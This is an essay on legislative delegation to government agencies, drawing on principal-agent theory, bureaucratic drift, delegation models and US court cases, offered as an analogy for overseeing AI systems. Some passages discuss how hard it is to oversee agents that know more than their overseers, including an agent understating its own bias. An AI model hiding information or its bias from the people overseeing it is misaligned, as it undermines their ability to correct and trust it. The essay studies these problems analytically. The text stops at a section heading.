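# Legislative delegation to government agencies as an analogy for delegating to AI

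## Why legislatures delegate, and why AI invites the comparison

In legislative delegation, a legislature passes a law in general terms and leaves a government agency to settle the details. Nearly every modern government works this way. The agency usually knows far more about its subject than the legislators who set it up, and political scientists have argued for decades about how much control those legislators keep. Some writers on artificial intelligence (AI) now ask a similar question about AI systems, because people give these systems tasks whose results they cannot always judge.

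For example, the Occupational Safety and Health Act, which the United States Congress passed in 1970, requires employers to keep their workplaces free of recognised hazards likely to cause death or serious harm. That requirement is too general to design a ventilation system from. Someone has to decide how much silica dust a worker may breathe over a shift, how the employer should measure it, and what kind of mask is adequate. Congress left such decisions to the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), an agency in the Department of Labor.

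Legislatures delegate partly because they lack time. Industry uses thousands of hazardous substances, and the 535 members of Congress also have to deal with taxes, defence and much else. Few of them are toxicologists, so more time would not help them much. Conditions also change, as when a new solvent comes on the market or a study links an old one to cancer. An agency can amend its rule under powers it already has, whereas Congress would need to pass a new law. McCubbins's *Abdication or Delegation?* compares delegation to seeing a doctor, who may in turn pass part of the work to a specialist. McCubbins also reports a less flattering explanation from critics of Congress. When the public demanded action on unsafe food or drugs and members could not agree on a remedy, they could create an agency and pass the problem on.

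### Principals, agents and what the agent can hide

Economists and political scientists study such arrangements with the principal-agent framework. The principal hands over authority, and the agent acts with it. Congress is a principal and OSHA is its agent. Patients and doctors have the same relationship, as do a company's owners and its managers. The agent's discretion is the range of choices it may make without asking the principal. Korinek and Balwit (2022) stress in *Aligned with Whom?* that an agent without enough discretion is of little use, because it cannot apply the knowledge or time that the principal lacks. They think economists' models tend to neglect this point. But the same discretion lets the agent do damage when its goals differ from the principal's.

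Two kinds of ignorance make the damage hard to prevent. The first is hidden action, which means that the principal cannot see what the agent does. Congress does not follow an OSHA inspector around a foundry, so it cannot tell whether the inspector opened the dust collector or just ticked the box. The second is hidden information, which means that the agent knows something relevant that the principal does not, whether about its own abilities and intentions or about the subject it is working on. If OSHA reports that a stricter dust limit would close half the foundries in Ohio, the agency's engineers may know that this is an exaggeration, but a senator has no quick way to find out.

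LaCroix (2026) explains in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* that economic theory attributes delegation problems to differences in information as well as conflicting goals. If principal and agent had the same information, the principal could in theory write a contract under which even an agent with quite different goals would serve her. An agent who shares all her goals may still do something she does not want because the two know different things. For example, an honest inspector with an outdated manual may pass a dangerous plant. Political scientists use the term agency loss for the gap between what the principal gets and what an equally informed agent with the same goals would have given her.

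### The chain from voter to inspector

Congress is an agent too, because voters delegate to legislators. Legislators then delegate to an agency, whose head delegates to the officials who write the rules and inspect plants. Delegation can fail at any of these steps.

Voters judge a legislator every few years, on many issues at once, and few could say how their representative voted on a safety bill. Organised groups pay closer attention. McCubbins describes a suspicion scholars have voiced since the 1930s, known as the "iron triangle", that members of a congressional committee fund an agency, the agency gives an industry influence over its policy, and the industry gives the members money and electoral support. This arrangement would benefit all three, possibly at the voters' expense.

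Hidden information is only part of the difficulty legislators have in controlling an agency. To reverse an agency's decision by law, the House and the Senate must agree, and then either the president must sign or a larger majority of both chambers must override the veto. McCubbins notes that an agency that pleases just one of these three may therefore be able to keep a policy the others dislike. An individual member of Congress also has little private reason to spend a month on the dust standard, because the benefits of good oversight are spread over everybody.

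The same problem recurs inside the agency, where the head of the agency is now the principal. The German sociologist Max Weber (1864–1920) recounts in *Bureaucracy* (1968 translation) that Frederick the Great of Prussia issued angry decrees to abolish serfdom, which came to nothing because his officials ignored them as the passing ideas of an amateur. They did so even though Frederick was an absolute monarch with every formal power over them.

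When one step in a chain of delegation works well, it also doesn't correct a failure at an earlier step. OSHA's inspectors might faithfully enforce a rule that Congress never wanted, or Congress might get exactly the rule it asked for but have asked for it on behalf of a lobby.

### Does delegation become abdication?

Weber concluded from cases like Frederick's that the political "master" is always "in the position of a dilettante facing the expert", whether the master is a king, an elected parliament or a people with the right to hold referendums. Officials then widen their advantage through secrecy, and they resist a parliament's own investigations because a badly informed parliament is a weak one. Elsewhere Weber wrote that in a modern state the actual ruler is "necessarily and unavoidably the bureaucracy". Lupia and McCubbins (1994), in *Designing Bureaucratic Accountability*, sum up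 this position as the claim that delegation is equivalent to abdication, in that the legislature keeps its formal authority but loses its say over policy.

Weber's own text is more guarded than that summary. Sager and Rosser (2021), in *Weberian Bureaucracy*, point out that he wrote the longer of his two accounts between 1910 and 1914 but never finished it, and that his widow published it. They also stress that his bureaucracy is an "ideal type", a deliberately sharpened model for comparing real administrations, not a description or a recommendation. Weber denied that being indispensable is enough to give officials power, since slaves were once indispensable too. He thought a constitutional king could often control his experts better than an absolute monarch could, because public criticism told him things his officials would not. He described rulers who set up councils of experts so that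 the experts would keep one another in check. He also thought private businesses knew more about their own trades than the officials who regulated them. Most of these remarks concern where a ruler can get a second source of information, and later defenders of legislative control built their case on much the same point.

Those defenders hold that legislators keep control through the way they set up delegation. *The Logic of Delegation*, by Kiewiet and McCubbins, disputed the then-conventional wisdom in American political science that delegation by the parties in Congress always ends in abdication. Legislators screen candidates for senior posts and set an agency's budget and the limits of its jurisdiction. They can reward an agency that serves them and punish one that does not. They can also write the procedures it must follow, which makes it harder for the agency to use its expertise against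 them. McCubbins argues that members of Congress need only enough information to infer, with some accuracy, whether the agency is serving their interests, which on this view does not require them to master toxicology.

That comparison makes the argument look slightly stronger than it is, because the patient soon learns the result. Silicosis, the lung disease caused by silica dust, often takes ten years or more to appear, and by then the legislators who approved of the agency's work may have retired.

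Lupia and McCubbins think both camps assumed what they needed to show. Scholars who expected abdication assumed that legislators cannot overcome their ignorance, while those who saw no problem assumed that legislators do overcome it merely because they have the means. Lupia and McCubbins argue instead that, when the legislature keeps its power to reward and punish, delegation amounts to abdication if and only if the agent has so much hidden knowledge about the consequences of its actions that legislators cannot tell the helpful actions from the harmful ones.

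The condition requires only that a legislator can tell good conduct from bad, which takes much less expertise than the agency has. Each way of learning enough to do this has a drawback. She can watch the agency directly, but that takes up the time delegation was meant to save. She can ask the agency, which may not answer frankly, or listen to an informed outsider, who may have his own reasons to mislead her. Lupia and McCubbins conclude from their model, and from a review of how Congress works, that legislators can often set things up so that they learn enough. How often they do so is an empirical question.

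### The parallel with AI

Caputo (2025), in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, explicitly compares AI systems to government agencies. Agencies know more about their fields than the legislatures that create them and the courts that review them, and they may depart from their original purpose through internal pressure or capture by the interests they regulate. Legislatures and courts have nevertheless found ways to empower agencies while overseeing them. Caputo sees the same two difficulties, superior knowledge and diverging goals, in AI systems. The paper is limited to the question of when people should let AI systems help govern AI. Caputo calls the analysis preliminary and accepts that administrative law does not fit the problem in many areas.

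A person who delegates to an AI system is in something like the position of Congress in 1970. If a manager asks an AI agent to cut a company's electricity bill, no list of instructions will cover everything the agent should leave alone. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, which explains the company's rules for how its models should behave, says that where instructions leave gaps, the model should fill in details on its own while taking care over side effects in the real world. Political scientists would call this discretion. Checking the result can be as hard as giving the instructions. The manager may see that the bill has gone down and still not know what the system changed, or whether the saving will last.

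AI companies have adopted some of the vocabulary. Anthropic uses the word "principals" for the parties its model Claude serves: the company itself, the operators who build products on the model, and the end users. OpenAI ranks instructions from the company, developers and users in a "Chain of Command", and a model should follow the higher authority when they conflict. OSHA has no such ranking to follow when the House, the Senate and the president disagree. Publishing a ranking doesn't ensure that a model will follow it.

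LaCroix sees a basic difference between human officials and AI systems in where their goals come from. Officials bring their own values to the job. An AI system, in LaCroix's view, has no inherent values, only the objectives that people give it, and its goals go wrong because nobody can specify an objective completely and correctly. Korinek and Balwit think the two cases are closer than they look. An employer who cannot remove a worker's dislike of hard work gets around it by offering bonuses, and programmers also have to work around the limits of the software they build on. People also try to change each other's goals directly, as parents do with children and officers with recruits.

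Current training methods seem to support Korinek and Balwit here. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers adjust a model so that its outputs match what human evaluators prefer. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) gives this method as an example of how alignment works differently in AI systems than in bureaucracies. Such training changes the agent more directly than a salary does. But evaluators can express preferences only about what they see and understand, so hidden information is a problem during training too.

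Korinek and Balwit also divide delegation into three steps. The principal has to work out what she wants and convey it to the agent, and the agent has to turn it into the right actions. When Congress delegates, any of these steps can fail. Its members may disagree about how many jobs to give up for more safety, the wording of the statute may hide the disagreement, and the agency may then misapply the wording.

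Their main distinction is between direct and social alignment. An AI system is directly aligned if it pursues goals consistent with those of its operator, the person or organisation that runs it, regardless of the effect on anyone else. It is socially aligned if its goals are consistent with those of society, taking into account everyone the system affects. In one of their examples, a developer builds a recommendation system to keep people on a social network for as long as possible, and it makes politics more polarised. If the developer is dismayed by this, direct alignment has failed, because he chose too narrow a goal. If he learns of the effect and carries on regardless, the same software is doing what he wants, and social alignment has failed instead.

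Social alignment is also harder to define. Members of a society disagree, and Kenneth Arrow showed around 1950 that no voting rule, short of letting one person dictate, can always combine their rankings into a single consistent one. Korinek and Balwit therefore settle for the choices on which nearly everyone agrees, such as saving lives.

In the chain from voter to inspector, an agency that does what Congress intended corresponds to direct alignment. Whether Congress intended what the public would want is a question of social alignment, and here the two cases differ, because a legislature has to face elections, while a person who instructs an AI system does not and may be a swindler. So even strong evidence that legislatures control their agencies would bear mainly on whether AI systems will do what their operators want. To protect everyone else, Korinek and Balwit look to laws and social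 norms, and to new norms that would apply directly to AI systems.

If legislatures with little expertise can hold expert agencies to their purposes, does that give people reason to expect that they can do the same with AI systems much more capable than themselves? The answer depends on how well legislatures control agencies, by what means, and whether those means still work when the capability gap (the difference in knowledge and skill between an agent and its overseers) is far wider than the one between a toxicologist and a senator.

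## Agency loss and drift: what is given up in exchange for expertise

When OSHA issues a dust limit that members of Congress dislike, its staff may not have worked hard enough on it, may have worked hard toward an aim that Congress did not share, or may have trusted a study that turned out to be mistaken. The agency may also have done just what the Congress of 1970 wanted, and the members now complaining were elected later and want something else.

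Laziness and diverging aims both cause agency loss, because an equally informed agent who shared Congress's goals would have done better. Trusting the mistaken study is an honest error rather than agency loss, because such an agent would have trusted it too. The error can still kill as many foundry workers as laziness or diverging aims can.

An agency may put in too little effort, which political scientists call slack, or move policy towards its own aims, which they call bureaucratic drift. Bueno de Mesquita and Stephenson (2007) make this distinction in *Regulatory Quality Under Imperfect Oversight*, though they note that some scholars count slack as a kind of drift and others call it shirking. Drift in their sense has many causes, including capture by the regulated industry, officials' interest in their next job, and a shared bias that distorts the staff's judgement. Drift caused by bias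 is hard to separate from honest error. An engineer who sincerely overrates every risk agrees with Congress about goals, but her mistakes all push policy in the same direction, as a zealot's decisions would.

The distinction matters because a remedy for slack may do nothing for drift. Bueno de Mesquita and Stephenson model an overseer, such as a court, that can only accept or reject a regulation and sees only part of the work behind it. A judge can see whether the agency answered the public's comments, but not how carefully its scientists argued among themselves. The agency therefore puts too much effort into the visible work and too little into the rest. If slack is the main problem, society gains from an overseer who dislikes regulation more than society does, because the agency must work harder to get a rule accepted (provided it does not give up altogether). If drift is the main problem,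 oversight helps society only when it stops the agency from regulating at all, so either a ban on regulation or no oversight would do at least as well.

McCubbins also distinguishes agency losses from agency costs, which include the agent's pay and the time and money the principal spends on supervision. Congress could therefore reduce its losses by watching OSHA more closely and still end up worse off. According to McCubbins, a loss occurs only when the agent can act without asking first, its interests conflict with the principal's, and the principal has no effective way to undo what the agent did.

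Coalitional drift occurs when new members with different aims join the legislature and policy moves away from the original bargain. Murray Horn and Kenneth Shepsle pointed out in 1989 that guarding against this kind of drift can increase drift by the agency itself, and vice versa. An agency that responds quickly to Congress will follow a new majority, while an agency that later majorities cannot reach is freer to pursue its own aims. Legislators who fear their successors can try to write everything down in advance. *The Nondelegation Doctrine and the Separation of Powers* (Epstein and O'Halloran 1999) quotes the political scientist Terry Moe, who says that such legislators specify an agency's duties "in excruciating detail" and so burden it with cumbersome structures that make it worse at its job.

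### How far an agency can move policy

To illustrate bureaucratic drift, suppose the strictness of a dust rule runs from 0, meaning no rule, to 10. The House of Representatives wants 3, the Senate 5 and the president 8, and each prefers policies closer to its own position. The two chambers agree on a law meant to produce 4, and the president signs it because he or she prefers 4 to no rule. The agency wants 9, and the law's wording lets it choose the number. For simplicity, assume that Congress cannot override a veto.

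The agency can set the rule at 8, and no new law will reverse it, because 8 is exactly what the president wanted. He will veto any change, even though both chambers would like to return to 4.

If the agency went all the way to 9, the House, the Senate and the president would all want a lower number. The president prefers 8, so he would accept anything between 7 and 9, because it would be closer to 8 than 9 is. The House and the Senate could therefore offer him a law just above 7, leaving the agency with less than it could have kept by stopping at 8.

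Every point from 3 to 8 is safe in the same way, because any change would move policy further from either the House or the president. An agency that disliked regulation and wanted 1 could bring the rule down to 3. The room for drift is therefore as wide as the disagreement among the principals. If the president had wanted 5, the agency that wanted 9 could have moved the rule only to 5. Epstein and O'Halloran make the same argument in two dimensions, where the three ideal points form a triangle and the agency picks the point in the triangle nearest to its own ideal.

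The founders of the American system meant to make government action difficult, but Epstein and O'Halloran (1999), in *Delegating Powers*, observe that the obstacles to passing a law also protect whatever an agency has already done. The separation of powers may therefore shift policymaking from Congress to the agencies without much changing the amount of policy.

The agency might stop short of 8 if its budget were threatened or if Congress had enough votes to override a veto. Congress can also limit the agency's choices in the original law. Farm laws, for example, might let officials set price supports only between 60 and 90 per cent of a benchmark called parity. If the dust law had allowed only rules from 3 to 5, the agency would have chosen 5, and a court could have struck down 8 without waiting for the House, the Senate and the president to agree. Epstein and O'Halloran point out that Congress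 could have written a benzene limit of one part per million into the 1970 Act, which would have left the Secretary of Labor with little choice. Procedural rules can also restrain drift without fixing a number. Earlier scholars, including McCubbins, had equated an agency's discretion with everything that no coalition could reverse. Epstein and O'Halloran argue that Congress chooses how much discretion to give within that limit.

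### What expertise is worth

In the dust example, Congress would have done best to write 4 into the law and leave the agency nothing to decide, because everybody already knew which rule they wanted. Delegation helps Congress only when the agency knows something that Congress does not. The economist Bengt Holmström modeled this trade in 1977, and Ball and Gao (2023) restate his model in a general form in *Benefiting from Bias*. The following is a simple case of their version.

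The principal knows only that the best policy is equally likely to lie anywhere between −1 and 1. The agent knows exactly where it lies, but prefers a policy that is higher by a fixed amount, b, called his bias. The principal's loss is the square of the distance between the policy she gets and the best one, so doubling the distance quadruples the loss.

If she allows the agent no discretion, she should fix the policy at 0, the middle of the range. The policy can then be wrong by as much as 1, and her average loss is 1/3. If she gives him full discretion, the policy will follow the facts perfectly but always be too high by b, so she loses b². With a bias of 0.3, that loss is 0.090, compared with 0.333 under the fixed rule. In this model, an equally informed agent who shared her goals would reduce the loss to zero, so the 0.090 is all agency loss, while the 0.333 comes from her own lack of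 information.

She can do better still by letting the agent choose any policy up to a cap. The right cap equals the policy she would choose if she knew only that the cap had stopped him. Suppose she sets it at 0.7 and the agent has a bias of 0.3. He wants to exceed the cap only if the best policy is above 0.4, so whenever it stops him, she can infer that the best policy is between 0.4 and 1. Her best guess is then the midpoint, 0.7, which is the cap she set. A higher cap would let through too much of his bias, and a lower one would too often block him when he had good reason to go high.

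By the same reasoning, the cap is 1 − b for any bias below 1, and the principal's average loss is then b² − (2/3)b³. At b = 0.3 this is 0.072. The cap binds in three cases out of ten, where it reduces her average loss from 0.09 to 0.03. She does not need a floor, because this agent never wants a policy that is too low.

| Agent's bias (b) | Loss from a fixed rule | Loss from full discretion | Best cap | Loss with the cap |
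|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.333 | 0.010 | 0.9 | 0.009 |
| 0.3 | 0.333 | 0.090 | 0.7 | 0.072 |
| 0.6 | 0.333 | 0.360 | 0.4 | 0.216 |
| 0.9 | 0.333 | 0.810 | 0.1 | 0.324 |

The cap hardly matters for a nearly loyal agent. But at a bias of 0.6, full discretion is worse than a fixed rule, and capped discretion is much better than either. Even at a bias of 0.9, a little discretion is better than none.

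These figures depend on some assumptions more than others. If the principal's loss were plain distance instead of squared distance, her average loss would be 0.5 under a fixed rule and 0.3 under full discretion, so she would still delegate. Bendor and Meirowitz (2004), in *Spatial Models of Delegation*, find that surprisingly few results about delegation depend on the principal's dislike of risk. Alonso and Matouschek (2008), in *Optimal delegation*, show that a single permitted range is the best arrangement when the agent's goals are close enough to the principal's, though it is not always the best otherwise.

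The principal in this example also knows the agent's bias, b, which real principals seldom do. Tanner (2018), in *Optimal Delegation Under Unknown Bias*, finds that if the harm to the principal rises steeply enough with the size of the error, she should still set one cap for every agent. Otherwise she gains by offering a choice of terms, so that agents with different biases choose different ones. Laussel and Long study voters who write a constitution for a future politician whose leanings they cannot foresee. They find that the voters should impose both a cap and a floor, and set them closer together the less sure they are of the politician's bias.

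### Allies and uncertainty

As b rises in the table, the cap falls. This is the ally principle: other things being equal, a principal gives more authority to agents who share her preferences. *Delegating to Enemies* (Gersen and Vermeule, 2012) describes the principle as the conventional starting point for work on delegation in economics, political science and law.

The model also implies that greater uncertainty favours delegation. If the best policy could lie anywhere from −2 to 2, a fixed rule would give the principal a loss of 1.333, while full discretion for an agent with a bias of 0.3 would still give a loss of 0.090, and the best cap would rise to 1.7. If the best policy could lie only between −0.3 and 0.3, the loss from a fixed rule would be just 0.030, and she should keep the decision for herself. The choice depends on how large the bias is relative to her uncertainty. Laussel and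 Long reach the same conclusion for their voters, who should allow a wider range when they are less certain about the state of the world. This result is encouraging for anyone who must rely on a much better informed agent, though it assumes that the bias stays the same however much the agent can do.

Epstein and O'Halloran compare how Congress handles airline safety and tax. Congress is happy to leave airline safety to an agency because the work is technical, nearly everyone wants fewer crashes at a bearable cost, and the public soon hears of any failure. Tax is also technical, but members of Congress themselves want to grant tax breaks to particular industries and would find that hard to arrange through an agency. Of the 136 major provisions they wrote into the Tax Reform Act of 1969, only three delegated any real authority.

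Neither principle always holds. *Optimal Delegation with a Finite Number of States* (Anesi and Seidmann, 2009) shows that both can fail if the world can be in only a few possible states, as when a chemical either causes cancer or does not. Among agents with a moderate bias, a slightly closer ally may then deserve less discretion. Gersen and Vermeule point to many cases in history and institutional practice in which the ally principle fails.

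Ball and Gao find an exception when the agent must acquire his expertise: depending on how hard the research is, the principal may prefer a slightly biased agent to a perfectly loyal one. This seems particularly relevant to agencies, which usually have to acquire their expertise. OSHA, for example, did not begin with a knowledge of silica, and somebody had to run the studies. An agency that can always fall back on a comfortable guess has less reason to do so. In Ball and Gao's model, the principal can encourage research by forbidding the agent's favourite guess and everything close to it, so that an agent who has learned nothing must choose something he dislikes. If the agent is perfectly loyal, his favourite guess is also the principal's, so forbidding it hurts them both when the research fails. If he is slightly biased, his favourite guess differs slightly from hers, and forbidding it hurts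 her less.

### How much discretion Congress gives

To test these ideas, Epstein and O'Halloran measured how much discretion 257 important federal laws passed between 1947 and 1992 gave the executive branch. They based their selection on a list that the political scientist David Mayhew had compiled for another purpose. For each law, they calculated the share of major provisions in *Congressional Quarterly*'s summary that gave a decision to the executive branch. They then reduced this score according to how many of fourteen kinds of constraint the law contained, including time limits, spending limits, public hearings and rights of appeal. For example, a law with 40 provisions, 20 of which delegate, starts with a score of 0.5. If it contains seven of the fourteen kinds of constraint, its score is halved to 0.25.

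The average score was 0.18. Twenty-five of the laws delegated nothing, many of them on taxes, Social Security or the minimum wage, and only nine scored above 0.5. The high-scoring laws tended to deal with defence, foreign policy, the environment or health. Discretion was highest in the 1960s and then fell. The share of provisions that delegated stayed about the same throughout, but Congress attached more and more constraints to them. Congress kept some of the most contentious subjects for itself, so these results fit badly with the view that it hands over its difficult decisions and forgets about them.

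Epstein and O'Halloran used party control as a rough measure of how far Congress and the president shared goals. After allowing for other influences, discretion was about four percentage points lower under divided government, when the president's party does not hold both chambers, than under unified government. That difference is more than a fifth of the average score. It fits the ally principle, but there were exceptions. Congress gave unusually little discretion under Jimmy Carter, whose party controlled both chambers, and unusually much in Richard Nixon's first term, when the opposing party controlled Congress.

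Congress also delegated more in complex subjects, as the uncertainty result would suggest, but this evidence is weaker. Epstein and O'Halloran measured complexity mainly by how many hearings a committee held, including hearings to oversee agencies. A committee may hold many oversight hearings because Congress has already delegated a lot in its field, so a high count may be a result of delegation rather than a sign of complexity. However, they got similar results when they used the breadth of a committee's responsibilities instead.

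The score gives every major provision equal weight, so a clause that lets an agency set safety standards for a whole industry counts the same as one that lets it design a grant form. It also measures only the discretion Congress wrote into the law, and an agency may use a little discretion badly or a great deal of it exactly as Congress hoped. Researchers can therefore use the data to test how legislators delegate, but not to measure how much agency loss follows.

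Party conflict also affects which agent Congress chooses. In 1988 Congress wanted to close surplus military bases, but had found this almost impossible through ordinary legislation because every base had a member to defend it. The Defense Department had the expertise, but it was part of a Republican administration, and the Democratic majority feared that it would pick bases in Democratic districts. (Two years later a Republican defence secretary proposed a list on which Democratic districts would have borne more than 99 per cent of the job losses.) Congress instead gave the task to an independent commission, and allowed no more than half of its staff to be former employees of the department. The secretary and Congress could each accept or reject the commission's list only as a whole, and the list would take effect unless Congress passed a resolution against it. The commission named 86 bases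 for closure, and an attempt to block the closures failed in the House by a wide margin.

### Whose intent, and how large a loss?

Drift means movement away from what the enacting legislature wanted, but it is not obvious that a legislature has preferences of its own. In the dust example, the original rule of 4 was nobody's ideal. When the agency moved the rule to 8, the House went from 1 away from its ideal to 5 away, and the Senate went from 1 to 3. The president, who had been 4 away, gained from the drift because the new rule matched his ideal. Calculating a single loss for "the principal" would require weights for the House, the Senate and the president, which the Constitution does not provide.

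A body that votes may not have a consistent ranking of its options. McNollgast's *The Political Economy of Law* traces this problem to the Marquis de Condorcet, who described it in 1785. Three legislators might, for example, be choosing between a strict dust limit, a moderate one and none. The first prefers them in that order. The second prefers moderate, then none, then strict. The third prefers none, then strict, and ranks moderate last because firms would pay for new equipment and workers would still fall ill. Two of the three prefer strict to moderate, two prefer moderate to none, and two prefer none to strict. Whichever option they adopt, a majority would prefer another. Some scholars infer from such results, and from Arrow's theorem, that a collective decision reflects only chance or the power of whoever controls the agenda.

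That conclusion seems too strong for most delegation. If all the legislators rank policies by their distance from a favourite point on one line, as in the drift example, the cycle cannot arise. Congress also has rules about who may propose what, and these usually end the process with a text that the necessary majorities accepted. One can measure drift from that text, as long as one remembers that it records a bargain. But wording such as "to the extent feasible" may hide a disagreement among the legislators who wrote it, and then there is little to measure drift from.

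Measuring the loss is harder still, because a real principal, unlike someone working through the model, does not know the best policy, which is why she delegated. If an agent with full discretion sets policy at 0.6, the best policy may have been 0.6 and the agent loyal, or 0.3 and the agent biased. She cannot tell which from one decision. Many decisions might reveal the bias if she is right that the best policies average 0, because the biased agent's choices would then average 0.3. But a loyal agent would produce the same record if she had underestimated the danger of dust all along. Moe writes more generally that Congress "cannot know exactly what its expert agents are doing or why".

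How often Congress punishes agencies doesn't show how much control it has over them. Until the late 1970s, most scholars took the rarity of budget cuts and rejected nominees as a sign that Congress had little control. Barry Weingast and Mark Moran replied that punishment would also be rare under perfect control, because an agency that fears punishment enough will never do anything to earn it. Epstein and O'Halloran call this the problem of observational equivalence.

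Epstein and O'Halloran compare an agency with the realistic alternative, lawmaking by congressional committees. When Congress set tariffs itself in the Smoot-Hawley Act of 1930, it let industries work out many of the rates that protected them. An agency could drift a long way and still do better than that. The principal also needs to know less to make this comparison. In Holmström's model, she can choose sensibly between a fixed rule and an agent without ever learning the best policy, as long as she has a fair idea of her own uncertainty and the agent's bias. Herrmann, Chari and colleagues address the same problem for AI systems in *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, asking when imperfect alignment is good enough to justify delegation. In both cases, someone has to estimate the agent's bias, and the agent, who knows most about it, may have reason to understate it.

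## Statutory mandates and procedural controls: steering an agent before it acts

A legislature that cannot measure an agency's bias can still limit the damage by deciding in advance what the agency may do and how it must do it. The law that gives an agency its powers usually covers both. Its mandate sets the agency's goals and the limits of its authority. Its procedural controls govern how the agency makes decisions, including whom it must notify, what evidence it needs and who may sue it.

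### How much to write into the law

A detailed mandate leaves little room for drift, but it can become outdated. Around 1960 Congress banned food additives and colourings that cause cancer in people or animals, whatever the dose. Chemists later learned to detect far smaller traces, and toxicologists learned how little harm some of them did. When the Food and Drug Administration tried to make an exception for two dyes with trivial risks, a federal court ruled in 1987 that the wording did not allow one, so the agency lacked the discretion to act on what it had since learned.

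The 1970 workplace safety Act takes the opposite approach. For toxic substances, it requires the Secretary of Labor to choose the standard that best protects workers' health "to the extent feasible", and OSHA does this by issuing rules for particular substances. Textile companies argued that a limit on cotton dust was unlawful unless OSHA also showed that its benefits justified its costs. In 1981, a five-justice majority of the Supreme Court disagreed. It took "feasible" to mean "capable of being done", and held that Congress had already weighed costs and benefits when it put workers' health ahead of everything except feasibility. As a result, the companies had to spend hundreds of millions of dollars.

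### Questions that Congress must answer itself

The Constitution gives legislative power to Congress, so the Supreme Court has had to decide how much of it Congress may delegate. Its main test dates from 1928 and requires Congress to supply an "intelligible principle" to guide whoever receives the power. In 1935 the Court struck down two parts of a New Deal recovery law for delegating too much. According to *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, it has not struck down a delegation under this test since then. In 2025, in *FCC v. Consumers' Research*, the Court declined to make the test stricter.

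An instruction as broad as protecting public health can pass the test. In the dust example, that would be like allowing the agency to choose any number from just above 0 to 10. But Congress must still name a purpose, and courts and critics can hold the agency to it.

The Court has imposed tighter limits through the major questions doctrine, under which the government needs clear authorisation from Congress before deciding certain matters of great economic and political significance. The Interstate Commerce Commission, the first modern federal regulator, faced a similar limit in 1897. Congress had required railway rates to be reasonable, and the commission had begun to set them. The Court held that Congress could delegate the power to set rates only explicitly, which Congress did not do until 1906.

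In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Court used the doctrine against the Environmental Protection Agency's plan to shift electricity generation towards cleaner sources. The agency had never used the law in this way, and the plan would have turned it from an environmental regulator into an energy regulator. A year later the Court blocked President Biden's cancellation of student loans on similar grounds.

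The most recent large case, the Supreme Court's *Learning Resources v. Trump* (2026), concerned a law that lets the president "regulate" imports in an emergency. President Trump had used it to impose tariffs, citing drug trafficking and trade deficits as the emergencies. Six of the nine justices held that the law did not authorise tariffs, but for different reasons. The Regulatory Review's *The Tariff Case and the Major Questions Doctrine* (2026) describes three camps. Chief Justice Roberts relied partly on the major questions doctrine, and only Justices Gorsuch and Barrett joined him in that. Justices Kagan, Sotomayor and Jackson reached the same result by ordinary interpretation. The other three justices would have upheld the tariffs.

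The justices also differ about what the doctrine is for. Gorsuch treats it as protecting Congress's constitutional role by requiring particularly clear words to grant a large power. Barrett treats it as common sense about how people use language. In the student-loan case, she gave the example of a parent who hands a babysitter a credit card and tells her to make sure the children have fun. The instruction would literally cover an overnight trip to an amusement park, but few parents would mean that.

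In Notice & Comment's *Tallying the Votes from Learning Resources*, Max Sarinsky, a lawyer who co-wrote a brief in the tariff case, counts at least five justices, and plausibly eight, as closer to Barrett's view. He also finds a majority for applying the major questions doctrine only when the claimed power is new, would transform the official's role and has great economic and political significance. He reaches that majority only by including Kagan's group, who seem to reject the doctrine altogether. Those justices would not apply it more widely, but that hardly means they accept his three conditions. *Meltdown in the Major Questions Doctrine* is gloomier, noting that a majority supported only thirteen pages of Roberts's opinion and that the other 157 pages in the case show how divided the conservative justices were.

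This does not much help an agency work out beforehand what it may do. Sarinsky notes that several justices who favour a strong version of the doctrine voted for the tariffs, while others who favour a weak version or none voted against them. He expects later cases to depend more on their facts than on judicial philosophy.

### Who decides what the mandate means

Most disputes are about smaller questions, and the Court has changed who decides them. *Chevron*, a 1984 case, concerned the term "stationary source" in the Clean Air Act, whose meaning depended on engineering and economics as much as on law. Justice John Paul Stevens, who wrote the opinion, reportedly told his colleagues, "When I get so confused, I go with the agency." Under *Chevron*, a court first asked whether Congress had settled the point. If the law was ambiguous, the court had to accept any reasonable reading by the agency,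 even when the judges would have chosen another.

The Court overruled *Chevron* in *Loper Bright* (2024), and judges must now find the best reading of a statute for themselves. Suppose a dust law could be read as letting the agency choose any number from 3 to 5 or any number from 3 to 8. Under *Chevron*, an agency that wanted 9 could adopt the second reading, if it was reasonable, and choose 8. A court now decides which range Congress meant, and the agency may have to stop at 5. That reduces drift if the judges read the law as Congress meant it. But judges have their own leanings, and they usually know less about dust than the agency does.

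The change seems to have mattered less than many expected. The Center for Progressive Reform's *Loper in Practice in the Lower Courts*, published in June 2026 by a group that favours regulation, reports an emerging view that the effect on results has been modest. In the first fourteen months, which it studied, courts often had to decide whether an earlier *Chevron* decision had already fixed a term's meaning, since *Loper Bright* left those decisions standing, and whether the term was really ambiguous, before looking for the best reading. The best reading may also be that Congress meant to leave the choice to the agency, as it may do with a word like "appropriate". The court then only checks that the agency has stayed within its limits.

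Congress also used to steer some agencies by making their heads hard to dismiss. On 29 June 2026, in *Trump v. Slaughter*, the Supreme Court held that the president may remove members of the Federal Trade Commission at will, overruling a 1935 precedent that had protected such officials. It made an exception for the Federal Reserve. Totenberg (2026), in *Supreme Court takes sledgehammer to much of federal government's regulatory structure*, reported that the decision removed most of the limits that protected regulatory agencies' independence. OSHA never had this independence because it belongs to a department whose head the president could already dismiss.

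The decision gives one principal more control at the expense of another. In the earlier example, the president wanted a dust rule of 8, and Congress had agreed on 4. The head of an independent agency who was loyal to the original bargain could have kept it at 4. If the president can replace the head, he can move the rule to 8 and then veto any law that would move it back. Justice Gorsuch, who agreed with the result in *Slaughter*, warned that the powers of these agencies "have just been reassigned to the President".

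*Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* argues that in all these decisions the Court is responding to the difficulty of understanding expert agencies by moving authority to bodies that judges and voters can understand. The article's best evidence is that the Court has deferred to agencies when that makes government simpler, as in 2025, when it told judges to stop second-guessing the scope of environmental reviews. The article acknowledges that partisanship may also play a part. It also makes a strong objection to the Court's approach, which is that a technical question does not become easier when a less expert body answers it.

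### How procedure can steer

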